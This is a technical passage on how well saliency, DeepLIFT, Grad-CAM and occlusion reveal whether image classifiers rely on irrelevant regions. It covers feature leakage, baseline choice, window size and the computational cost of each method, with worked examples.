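Saliency can highlight unused regions for reasons other than noise. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block, placed at random on the top or bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the label. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

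A ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the block with the line pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks did not rely on it. Saliency nevertheless highlighted both blocks, wrongly marking the line pattern as important.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient at the unused block reflects what would happen if parts of a digit appeared there, because in other images the digit is there. To test this explanation, they trained networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Saliency then highlighted only the top block. These networks scored about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, close to chance, which confirms that they had learned to use only the top block.

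They also proved a version of the result for an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. Each input has *d* blocks, and one of the first *d*/2, chosen at random, contains the signal. The other blocks contain only weak noise. There is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the two classes whose gradient has the same size on each of the first *d*/2 blocks and is zero on the others. With ten blocks, only a fifth of the attribution falls on the block that contains the signal, and the rest falls on the four other blocks that could have contained it. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

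Colour charts can appear at different places around a mole, so leakage could make saliency highlight bare skin where a chart might have been. If the mask covers only the chart in the current image, this leakage lowers the overlap score even for a classifier that relies entirely on charts, which could partly hide the shortcut.

Nobody knows which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues trained new networks on partly blanked images. One set of images kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another only those with the smallest. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the small-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels. For a simpler network that read house numbers, the large-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy. The comparison relies on the new networks learning the same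 features as the original one, so it is weaker evidence than the BlockMNIST results.

SmoothGrad did not stop the leakage in BlockMNIST at any of three noise levels, and occlusion leaked too. Robust training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible, did stop the leakage, and saliency maps of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. In the test with blanked images, robust training also raised the accuracy advantage of large-gradient pixels. With 20% of the pixels kept, the advantage was between −5 and 2 percentage points for three ordinary networks and roughly 15 points for their robust versions.

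That improvement comes with lower accuracy. In Herdt and colleagues' experiments, the robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary one. Robust training also produces a different model, which may use different features, so a clean map of the robust model is not evidence that the original classifier ignored a region.

### Logits that change while the probabilities stay the same

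Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function *g* of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever *g* is. This also adds the gradient of *g* to the gradient of each logit.

This freedom can produce both false alarms and misses. The deliberately altered network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* produced false alarms, since its Grad-CAM maps always lit up the upper left corner. A miss occurs if a classifier has logits *z₁* and *z₂* and we subtract *z₁* from both. The new logits are 0 and *z₂* − *z₁*. The probabilities don't change, but the first logit is now constant, so the saliency map for the first class is completely black.

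The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent such a change to a classifier, though nobody would make one by accident. Lerma and Lucas note that separate training runs could produce networks that behave alike but have very different logits. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the gradients of ordinary networks still look as sensible as they do because a logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. On this view, saliency could highlight a background because it is typical of the class, even if it doesn't help distinguish that class from the others.

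Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by training networks to model the images better. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 78.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A version trained with score matching, which pushes the gradients towards those of a good image model, reached 72.2%, and one trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient reached 76.6%. They then replaced the pixels that saliency ranked lowest with the image's mean colour and measured how much accuracy remained. Both modified networks did better on this test than the ordinary one.

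More surprisingly, the modified networks' gradients were also better than the ordinary network's at identifying pixels the ordinary network did not need. This suggests that the gradients improved partly because they followed the objects in the photographs more closely, regardless of which network was making the decision. That would help on a test like this, but not in finding a shortcut that only one of the networks had learned.

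### Randomisation checks

A saliency map that depends on the image but not the model is useless for finding shortcuts, because it would highlight a colour chart whether or not the classifier used it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced two checks for this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method passes if the maps differ substantially.

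Saliency and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the weights in every layer were random.

Saliency passes randomization-based sanity checks, but this is weaker evidence in its favour than many people took it to be. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise also does extremely well on them. The checks often compare maps by SSIM, and two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM near zero because their covariance is near zero. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may be part of why saliency passes.

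Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, randomising the later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so an accurate map leaves the patch dark before and after. In a ResNet-34, whose connections let signals skip layers, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Binder and colleagues also compared maps with the effect of covering parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed saliency in this comparison, although it had failed the checks.

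Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. When the image is a single digit on a black background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Maps from random networks highlighted both photographs, while maps from the trained network highlighted only the relevant one. Guided Backpropagation did as well as saliency.

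This result is hard to reconcile with the BlockMNIST result, where the positions were also random but saliency highlighted the irrelevant block. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps from examples, while Shah and colleagues also measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the unused block across the whole test set. The tasks also differ, and leakage may depend on what the network has to recognise.

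## DeepLIFT and the choice of baseline

DeepLIFT avoids saturation by measuring the whole change in the output between a baseline image and the actual image, not just the slope at the actual image. For any unit *t* in the network, let Δ*t* be its value for the image minus its value for the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions *C* of the inputs *xᵢ* to add up to the change:

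Σ *C*(Δ*xᵢ*, Δ*t*) = Δ*t*

This property is called summation-to-delta. If the benign logit is 1 for the baseline and 4 for a photograph, the contributions of all the pixels must add up to 3. There are many ways to divide this change among the pixels, so DeepLIFT also needs rules for dividing it.

### From multipliers to pixel scores

The rules use multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in the input that made it:

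*m*(Δ*x*, Δ*t*) = *C*(Δ*x*, Δ*t*) ÷ Δ*x*

It resembles a derivative, but covers a finite change. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If inputs *xᵢ* affect *z* through hidden units *yⱼ*, then

*m*(Δ*xᵢ*, Δ*z*) = Σⱼ *m*(Δ*xᵢ*, Δ*yⱼ*) · *m*(Δ*yⱼ*, Δ*z*)

The software runs the baseline and the image through the network, records every unit's value for both, and computes multipliers backward from the logit in a single pass. In a layer that computes a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a unit with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output from baseline to image divided by the change in its input. If the input barely changes, the software uses the ordinary derivative instead to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

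Take the two-square model from the discussion of saturation, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x₁* − *x₂*), with both squares white and a black baseline.

| Quantity | Baseline | Image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of each square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Output of the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output of the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1 ÷ −2, or 0.5. The weighted sums before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so each square's multiplier is −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the square's change in brightness gives a contribution of 0.5, whereas the gradient gives 0. The two contributions add up to 1, the full change in the output.

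This guarantee covers the whole image, but not each region. Blacking out only one square leaves the output at 1, although that square's contribution is 0.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves more generally that, unless a model behaves linearly, DeepLIFT's scores cannot match the effect of removal for every possible set of pixels. The total score of an irrelevant region is therefore an estimate of the model's reliance on it, even when the scores for the whole image add up exactly.

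Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the logits to input features. To correct for features that raise every logit equally, they suggest subtracting a pixel's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the chosen class. With two classes, this leaves half of the pixel's contribution to the difference between the logits.

### Features that matter only together

Rescale can miss a shortcut that works in combination with another feature. Suppose a classifier's benign score is the smaller of two signals, 1 for a colour chart and 0.8 for smooth skin, and both signals are 0 for the baseline. The score is 0.8, and removing either feature would lower it to 0. If the network computes this score as *chart* − ReLU(*chart* − *skin*), Rescale gives the full 0.8 to the skin and nothing to the chart.

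Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive and negative changes that reach a unit, then averages the effect of each with and without the other. In this example, the chart and the skin each get 0.4.

RevealCancel can also let more noise through, because it may assign importance to a small positive change that a negative one cancels. Neither rule did best in every published test. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse on handwritten digits, but on simulated DNA sequences, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer gave less noise than using RevealCancel throughout.

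Users of common software may not have this choice. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, supports only Rescale in its *DeepLift* implementation, so its results can have the same miss as in the chart example.

### How the baseline hides or favours a feature

DeepLIFT's last step multiplies each pixel's multiplier by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for a black tag, so DeepLIFT cannot highlight the tag, however much the classifier relies on it.

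A linear example shows the size of this effect. Two classifiers both multiply the brightness of an object, 0.8, by 2. One also detects a black tag by multiplying the tag's brightness by −3, while the other detects a white tag by multiplying its brightness by 3.

| Baseline | Object | Black tag | White tag | Black tag's share | White tag's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.65 |
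| Grey (0.5) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| White (1) | −0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

The shares are overlap scores for a mask that covers the tag. The two classifiers are equally sensitive to their tags, and neither changes from row to row. Yet the black tag's score ranges from 0 to 0.88, and the white tag's from 0 to 0.71. Switching from a black baseline to a white one would reverse a ranking of the classifiers by how much they use the tag.

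The same problem affects individual colour channels. A pure red patch is 0 in the green and blue channels, so with a black baseline all its attribution comes through the red channel. If a classifier recognises the patch by its lack of green, the map will not show that.

Every row of the table satisfies summation-to-delta. The rows differ because each measures the change from a different baseline, and which baseline is useful depends on what an auditor wants to know. Removing a tag from an X-ray means replacing it with whatever would otherwise be there, which is not always black. A grey baseline can also miss a tag, because DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to pixels of the same grey.

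### What a baseline of zero means

Shrikumar and colleagues use a baseline of zeros for handwritten digits because those images have a black background. They advise choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several baselines. Captum uses zero if the user does not supply a baseline.

Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel, so a baseline of zeros stands for that average colour, not black. Herdt and colleagues point out that their baseline of zeros corresponds to a grey image for their ImageNet models. Two groups can therefore both report a "zero baseline" while their attributions have different blind spots. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the baseline among the choices that users of attribution methods rarely see, and recommends reporting it.

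The choice of baseline can also affect tests of DeepLIFT. Herdt and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with three other methods, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, on insertion and deletion tests, often using maps of hidden layers. DeepLIFT had the best score in six of eight comparisons. But the deletion test replaced pixels with the same grey that DeepLIFT used as its baseline. Both therefore represented missing pixels in the same way, which may have helped DeepLIFT against methods that use no baseline.

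One remedy is DeepLIFT SHAP, described in Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, which computes a map for each of many baselines and averages the maps. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* recommends this over using a single average baseline, which it says also introduces bias. The two approaches can give considerably different maps in a nonlinear network. They give the same map in a linear model, because averaging *w*(*x* − baseline) over many baselines gives *w*(*x* − average baseline), so a pixel of exactly average brightness still gets zero.

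For a known irrelevant feature, an auditor could set the baseline to the same photograph with the feature painted out. All the other pixels would then match the baseline and score zero, so the scores inside the mask would add up to the change in the logit when the feature is present. This total would directly measure how much the classifier relies on the feature, though its accuracy would depend on how well the feature was painted out. The overlap score would be useless, since it would equal 1 for any classifier whose map was not entirely zero.

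Another option is to leave out the final multiplication. Captum has a setting that returns only the multipliers, which in the linear example are −3 for the black tag and 2 for the object, whatever the baseline. The tag then gets a nonzero score, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output. Like saliency, they describe how sensitive the output is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it.

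### Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT is closer to older gradient methods than its separate vocabulary suggests. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with Rescale equals the difference from the baseline times a modified gradient. For a unit that computes *f*(*z*), with *z̄* as its input for the baseline, the modified gradient replaces the derivative with

(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z̄*)) ÷ (*z* − *z̄*)

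Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit's value back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they added to the unit. Ancona and colleagues show that one common version, ε-LRP, equals the pixel value times a modified gradient, in which *f*(*z*) ÷ *z*, a nonlinear unit's output divided by its input, replaces the unit's derivative. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the derivative. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore gives the same map as gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel.

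Both methods thus have an implicit baseline of zero and assign zero attribution to any pixel with that value. This probably helps explain why reversing the encoding of black and white changed the relevance-propagation maps in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments.

DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient times input if the network has no biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Most networks have biases, and they can make the two maps very different. The two-square model has a bias of 1 inside its ReLU, so gradient times input gives each white square 0 while DeepLIFT gives it 0.5.

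Bias terms can also make gradient times input overstate a feature's importance. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes ReLU(*x* − 10). When *x* is 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to *x* and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to *x*. A background signal that barely crosses a unit's threshold can therefore look much more important in a gradient-times-input map than in a DeepLIFT map.

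Integrated Gradients, a related method, averages the gradient at points on a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline. It also gives each white square 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that its scores correlated very highly with DeepLIFT's in most of their tests, so DeepLIFT can serve as a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. In Shrikumar and colleagues' digit experiment, however, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST, so the advantage in the two-square model may often be small in practice.

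The approximation can fail when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(*x₁* − 1) · ReLU(*x₂*). If both inputs are 2 and the baseline is 0, the output rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale rule, with an ordinary gradient for the multiplication, gives each input a contribution of 2, so the total is 4, twice the actual change. This matters for vision transformers, which multiply signals throughout the network.

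Newer code in Captum divides the effect of a multiplication between the two signals, so each input gets a score of 1 in this example. Captum can also report the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. A large difference reveals a failure of this kind, but a small one is not evidence that the baseline is suitable.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

A network's early layers may detect a colour chart, but its later layers determine whether the chart counts for or against a class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested whether maps depend on those later layers. They compared DeepLIFT with seven other families of methods that change the rules of the backward pass, including LRP, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad. Only DeepLIFT passed in full.

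They first compared maps of the correct class with maps of a random class for 200 photographs. The failing methods produced almost identical maps for both classes, with a structural similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. They then randomised the network's weights from the last layer backwards, which separated the methods into the same two groups.

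Many of the failing methods fail because they pass back only or mostly positive contributions. Suppose each layer passes scores back through the same matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Starting from one output, the two inputs' scores have a ratio of 2 to 1 after one layer, 5 to 4 after two and 14 to 13 after three. Starting from the other output, the ratio after three layers is 13 to 14. With more layers, the maps for the two outputs become indistinguishable, and the later layers can only make the whole map stronger or weaker.

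DeepLIFT avoids this failure because positive and negative contributions can influence each other during its backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the other methods.

The simple version of relevance propagation, which equals gradient times input, does not have the problem, but the versions that emphasise positive contributions do. On the skin images, those versions would give nearly the same map for "benign" and "malignant", and they could highlight the chart's edges even if the later layers ignored them. Passing the test shows that DeepLIFT's maps contain information from the later layers, but not that they assign it to the right pixels.

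### A patch of noise that carries no information

Kim and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT in the CIFAR-10 experiment in which they put a block of random noise in the corner of every training image. They used the same block for all the images. The network reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the original images. Kim and colleagues then added up the absolute attribution inside the block for each test image.

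DeepLIFT and Kim and colleagues' own method, RectGrad, put little attribution on the block, and a smoothed version of RectGrad put the least. Saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all put what they call non-trivial amounts on it. Kim and colleagues show the amounts only as box plots.

RectGrad's maps are sparse by design, so for these results Kim and colleagues kept only the top 5% of scores in the other methods' maps. That leaves about 51 of an image's 1,024 pixels, about five of which would lie in the block by chance. DeepLIFT's low total means that few of its strongest scores fell in the block, since any weaker scores there counted as zero. The measure is also a sum, not a share of each map's total, so it partly depends on the scale of each method's scores.

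It is also uncertain whether the trained network ignored the block. Because the block never varied, it acted much like a constant, and training did little to make the network insensitive to changes in it. Replacing the block in test images and recording the change in the network's output would settle this, but the comparison assumes that a feature with no information about the label should get almost no attribution.

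Kim and colleagues do not state DeepLIFT's baseline. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a baseline of zero would have been mid-grey. With that baseline, DeepLIFT and gradient times input would both multiply by the pixel value as their last step, yet gradient times input put more attribution on the block. DeepLIFT's low score would then come from its multipliers and not from the block's brightness. Why Integrated Gradients did worse is harder to explain, because Ancona and colleagues found that it closely matches DeepLIFT.

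A second experiment offers some evidence that DeepLIFT identifies unneeded pixels well. Kim and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest with a constant value, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. DeepLIFT had the second-lowest loss score, 0.39, behind RectGrad's 0.34, while saliency and a random ranking both scored about 0.44. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels instead, DeepLIFT did barely better than the random ranking.

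Later work weakens the evidence for RectGrad more than the evidence for DeepLIFT. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) found that RectGrad leaves dark areas unhighlighted even when they are highly relevant, because its last step multiplies by the pixel values, and proposes dropping that step. Sixt and colleagues' finding is more serious, since a method that hardly responds to the later layers could leave the block unhighlighted whether or not the network used it. DeepLIFT passed their test, so its low score on the block is more likely to reflect how little the network used it.

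## Occlusion, its cost and its window size

Occlusion works on any classifier whose scores are available, because it needs neither gradients nor rules for dividing credit among pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used it to test whether a network recognises the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings, which is close to testing whether it relies on an irrelevant region.

The algorithm has four steps:

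1. Run the image through the classifier and record the score of the chosen class.
2. Cover a square window in the top left corner with a fill value, such as grey. Run the altered image and subtract its score from the original one.
3. Slide the window by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it.

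If *nᵢ* windows cover pixel *i*, its attribution is

*aᵢ* = (1 ÷ *nᵢ*) Σ [*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x_w*)]

where the sum runs over those windows, *S* is the class score, *x* is the image and *x_w* is the image with window *w* covered. A positive value means that covering the pixel and its neighbours lowers the score.

Zeiler and Fergus covered part of an image with a grey square and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. They concluded from three such examples that the network locates objects. The examples support this, but a large drop in probability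 when the object is covered does not rule out a smaller reliance on the background.

Implementations differ in the last step. Captum averages overlapping windows, as described above. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, assign each drop to the centre of its window and enlarge the resulting grid by interpolation. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, add up the scores of all windows that cover a pixel.

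Adding the drops from overlapping windows gives less attribution to pixels near the edges of the image, because fewer windows cover them. In decoy MNIST, if every 3 by 3 window at stride 1 caused the same drop, averaging would give the corner squares 8.2% of the attribution, which is their share of the image, but adding would give them only 5.3%.

### Counting the forward passes

Each window position needs its own forward pass. For an image of *H* by *W* pixels, a window of *h* by *w* pixels and a stride of *s*, the number of positions is

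(⌊(*H* − *h*) ÷ *s*⌋ + 1) × (⌊(*W* − *w*) ÷ *s*⌋ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The original image needs one more pass.

| Image | Window | Stride | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 676 |
| 28 × 28 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 81 |
| 227 × 227 | 23 × 23 | 1 | 42,025 |
| 227 × 227 | 23 × 23 | 10 | 441 |
| 227 × 227 | 23 × 23 | 23 | 81 |

In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Bekkemoen and Langseth chose occlusion windows of 3 pixels for digits and 23 pixels for photographs.

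In the last row of the table, nine windows of 23 pixels span only 207 of the 227 pixels, which leaves a 20-pixel strip uncovered along the right and bottom edges. The strip makes up about 17% of the image, and a hospital tag inside it would get no attribution however much the classifier relied on it. Adding a smaller window at the end of each row and column covers the strip and raises the number of positions to 100.

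The other three methods cost far less:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 (image and baseline) | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the chosen layer |
| Occlusion | 1 + number of positions | 0 |

In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) timed several methods on a network that classifies short video clips. Grad-CAM took 0.021 seconds per map and occlusion took 4.759 seconds, more than 200 times as long. The ratio depends on the number of window positions. Bansal and colleagues used a stride of 3 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. With a 29-pixel window, that takes 4,356 passes per image, or about 7.6 million to run one classifier on all 1,735 of their images.

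Occlusion's disadvantage in computation shrinks a little when an auditor wants maps for many classes. Each forward pass returns the scores for every class, so one set of passes produces all the maps, whereas saliency, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM need a new backward pass for each class.

### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a larger stride, since doubling it cuts the number of passes to about a quarter. But this makes the map coarser, and two windows may each cover only part of a small feature. Running many covered images in one batch on a graphics processor also saves time, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

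Uchiyama and colleagues replace the extra forward passes with an estimate from the gradient. If *vᵢ* is the fill value at pixel *i*, the drop from covering a window is roughly

*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x_w*) ≈ Σ (*xᵢ* − *vᵢ*) · ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*

where the sum runs over the pixels in the window. One forward and one backward pass therefore provide estimates for every window. They tested this on their own version of occlusion, whose windows follow moving objects through a video. With 196 windows, the estimate cut the time per map from 0.728 to 0.302 seconds.

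Accuracy here is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The estimate lowered it from 0.489 to 0.428 for one convolutional network and from 0.507 to 0.460 for another. On a different dataset, it slightly raised the score for two other networks, one of them a transformer. The estimate assumes that covering a window is a small change, which is doubtful when the window hides a bright tag. It also reintroduces saturation, because in the two-square model the estimated drop is zero even for a window that covers both bright squares, although actually covering them would cause a drop of 1.

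Valois and colleagues draw window positions at random, favouring places with large gradients, and discard windows that overlap too much. This reduces the number of windows, but a shortcut with a small gradient may get few or none. Their method also measures how much each window changes the network's last internal features before the class scores, whereas ordinary occlusion measures the change in the scores themselves. A region could therefore stand out because it changes features that have no weight in the final layer.

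An auditor who already has a mask can avoid most of the computation by covering the whole masked region at once. This takes one extra forward pass but gives only a single number for the region.

### Windows larger or smaller than the feature

A window wider than the feature spreads the feature's score onto neighbouring pixels. With a 23-pixel window at stride 1, a pixel within 22 pixels of a tag shares at least one window with it and so gets some of its attribution.

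Suppose a classifier relies only on a tag of 8 by 8 pixels, away from the edges of the image, and its score falls in proportion to the number of tag pixels that a window covers. Averaging the overlapping windows then gives these overlap scores:

| Window width in pixels | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.45 |
| 23 | 0.09 |
| 35 | 0.04 |

The classifier relies on the tag equally in every row. An overlap score of 0.09 is far above the tag's share of the image (about 0.001), but it could still look reassuringly low. The spread of attribution can also cause false alarms. If a colour chart lies 10 pixels from a mole and the classifier uses only the mole, a 23-pixel window will give part of the mole's attribution to the chart.

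A window smaller than the feature can understate the feature's importance, because the classifier may still use the uncovered part. A 3 by 3 window hides at most 9 of the 16 pixels in a corner square of decoy MNIST. The other 7 still have the shade that reveals the digit, so the score may hardly change even if the classifier relies heavily on the square.

Bansal and colleagues demonstrated both effects with images of a tennis ball on a black background, one with a ball 19 pixels wide and the other with a ball 84 pixels wide. They used windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the window and became larger than the ball. For the large ball, the maps were blank at 5, 17 and 29 pixels. A 29-pixel window covers only about 12% of the square around that ball, so enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it.

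The maps may be blank partly because they use probabilities. The example prediction had a probability of 0.998. If covering part of the ball halved the log-odds, the probability would still be about 0.957. A map of the logit might therefore have shown the large ball more clearly.

They also made occlusion maps of 1,735 photographs with a 29-pixel window and compared them with maps made at 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. On average, these maps were less alike than those made by varying the settings of SmoothGrad or of a method that learns which parts of an image to blur. Robust training, which had made gradient maps more stable, did not make occlusion maps significantly more consistent.

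Changing the window size by even one pixel can affect conclusions drawn from an occlusion map. Bansal and colleagues used maps made with 52-, 53- and 54-pixel windows to locate the main object in an image. The maps looked almost identical, but the error for a single image typically varied by about 10% of its mean. Averages over a whole dataset tend to hide such differences.

No single window width suits every feature. The Grad-CAM paper compares windows of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and selects 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That choice was based on how the maps looked, and a hospital tag may be much smaller than a cat. For a known irrelevant region, a sensible first choice is a window about as large as the region. Repeating the test at half and double that width would show how much the result depends on window size.

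### Redundant features

Occlusion with a well-chosen window can still miss a shortcut if the image contains a second copy of it. The two-square model outputs the sum of the two squares' brightness, up to a maximum of 1. Either bright square is enough to reach that maximum, so covering only one doesn't change the output.

| Covered with black | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | |
| First square | 1 | 0 |
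| Second square | 1 | 0 |
| Both squares | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion with a window that covers only one square at a time assigns zero importance to both, although the output depends entirely on them. If the squares are in opposite corners, only a window as large as the image would cover both. Decoy MNIST has four corner squares with the same shade, so occlusion could also miss that a classifier trained on it relies on those squares.

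The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains this by relating occlusion to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over contexts with different parts of the image present. Occlusion measures the effect only when everything else is present. In the two-square model, a square adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present, so its Shapley value is 0.5 but its occlusion score is 0.

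The same restriction can make occlusion count an effect twice. In the example where the benign score is the smaller of the chart and skin signals, removing either one lowers the score from 0.8 to 0. Occlusion therefore attributes 0.8 to each feature, which adds up to twice the score, but it does show that the score depends on the chart, which DeepLIFT's Rescale rule missed.

Covering two windows at a time would show that the two squares are redundant, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 81 positions at stride 23 form 3,240 pairs, and the 42,025 positions at stride 1 form about 883 million. A single pass is enough with a mask that includes every copy of the feature.

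### Regions that help in some contexts and hurt in others

A region's effect can also change sign with the context. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study what they call contextual distractors, regions that lower the logit of the chosen class when added to the rest of the image but may raise it when little else is visible.

They first created the effect deliberately by training networks to distinguish dogs, cats and birds with a red marker on every dog image, 30% of cat images and no bird images. They then divided cat images into 64 patches, hid random sets of patches, and measured how the marker changed the cat logit in each resulting context. For each network, they kept 100 images in which the marker raised the logit in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. The average effect for ResNet-50 was +0.35 in weak contexts and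 −0.37 in strong ones. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it was +0.92 and −1.33.

The marker probably works as a sign of an animal when little else in the image is visible, and as a sign of a dog when a cat is clearly visible. Ordinary occlusion would test the marker only in the second situation.

Nagarajan and colleagues then looked for natural examples in Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which people have judged whether regions belong to the main object. They kept 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16 that were outside the main object and that helped in weak contexts but hurt in strong ones. Because they selected the regions for this behaviour, the counts do not indicate how common it is.

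In a photograph of a stove, for example, adding the fire when much of the stove was visible lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, because the average included contexts in which adding the fire raised the logit.

As an alternative, they used the least core, a way of sharing out a total that comes from game theory. Let *v*(*S*) be the logit when only the patches in set *S* are visible, and let *xᵢ* be the share given to patch *i*. The shares must add up to the logit of the full image, and every set of patches must satisfy

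Σ *xᵢ* ≥ *v*(*S*) − ε

where the sum runs over the patches in *S*. The least core consists of the shares that allow the smallest possible ε. If the stove has a high logit without the fire, its patches must receive nearly that much, which leaves little for the fire. The fire's share was 0.85.

Over all the selected regions, the Shapley value averaged 2.34 and the least-core share averaged 1.26 for ResNet-50, compared with 2.18 and 1.65 for ViT-B/16. For 200 other regions per network that affected the output without changing sign in this way, Shapley values were slightly lower than least-core shares on average. The gap therefore seems to be related to the change of sign, although the researchers also selected the two groups differently.

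The study did not test occlusion. Covering the fire in the complete photograph would probably raise the "stove" logit, so occlusion would give the fire negative attribution. That correctly describes the effect of removing the fire from this photograph. But a map that shows only positive values would leave the fire dark, even though the network might still use the fire to label a half-hidden stove. The least core takes more contexts into account but requires much more computation. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 sets of patches per image, whereas covering each patch once would take 64 passes.

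### Fill values and missingness bias

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so occlusion has to fill the covered window with something. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Black and the average colour of the training images are also common. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values.

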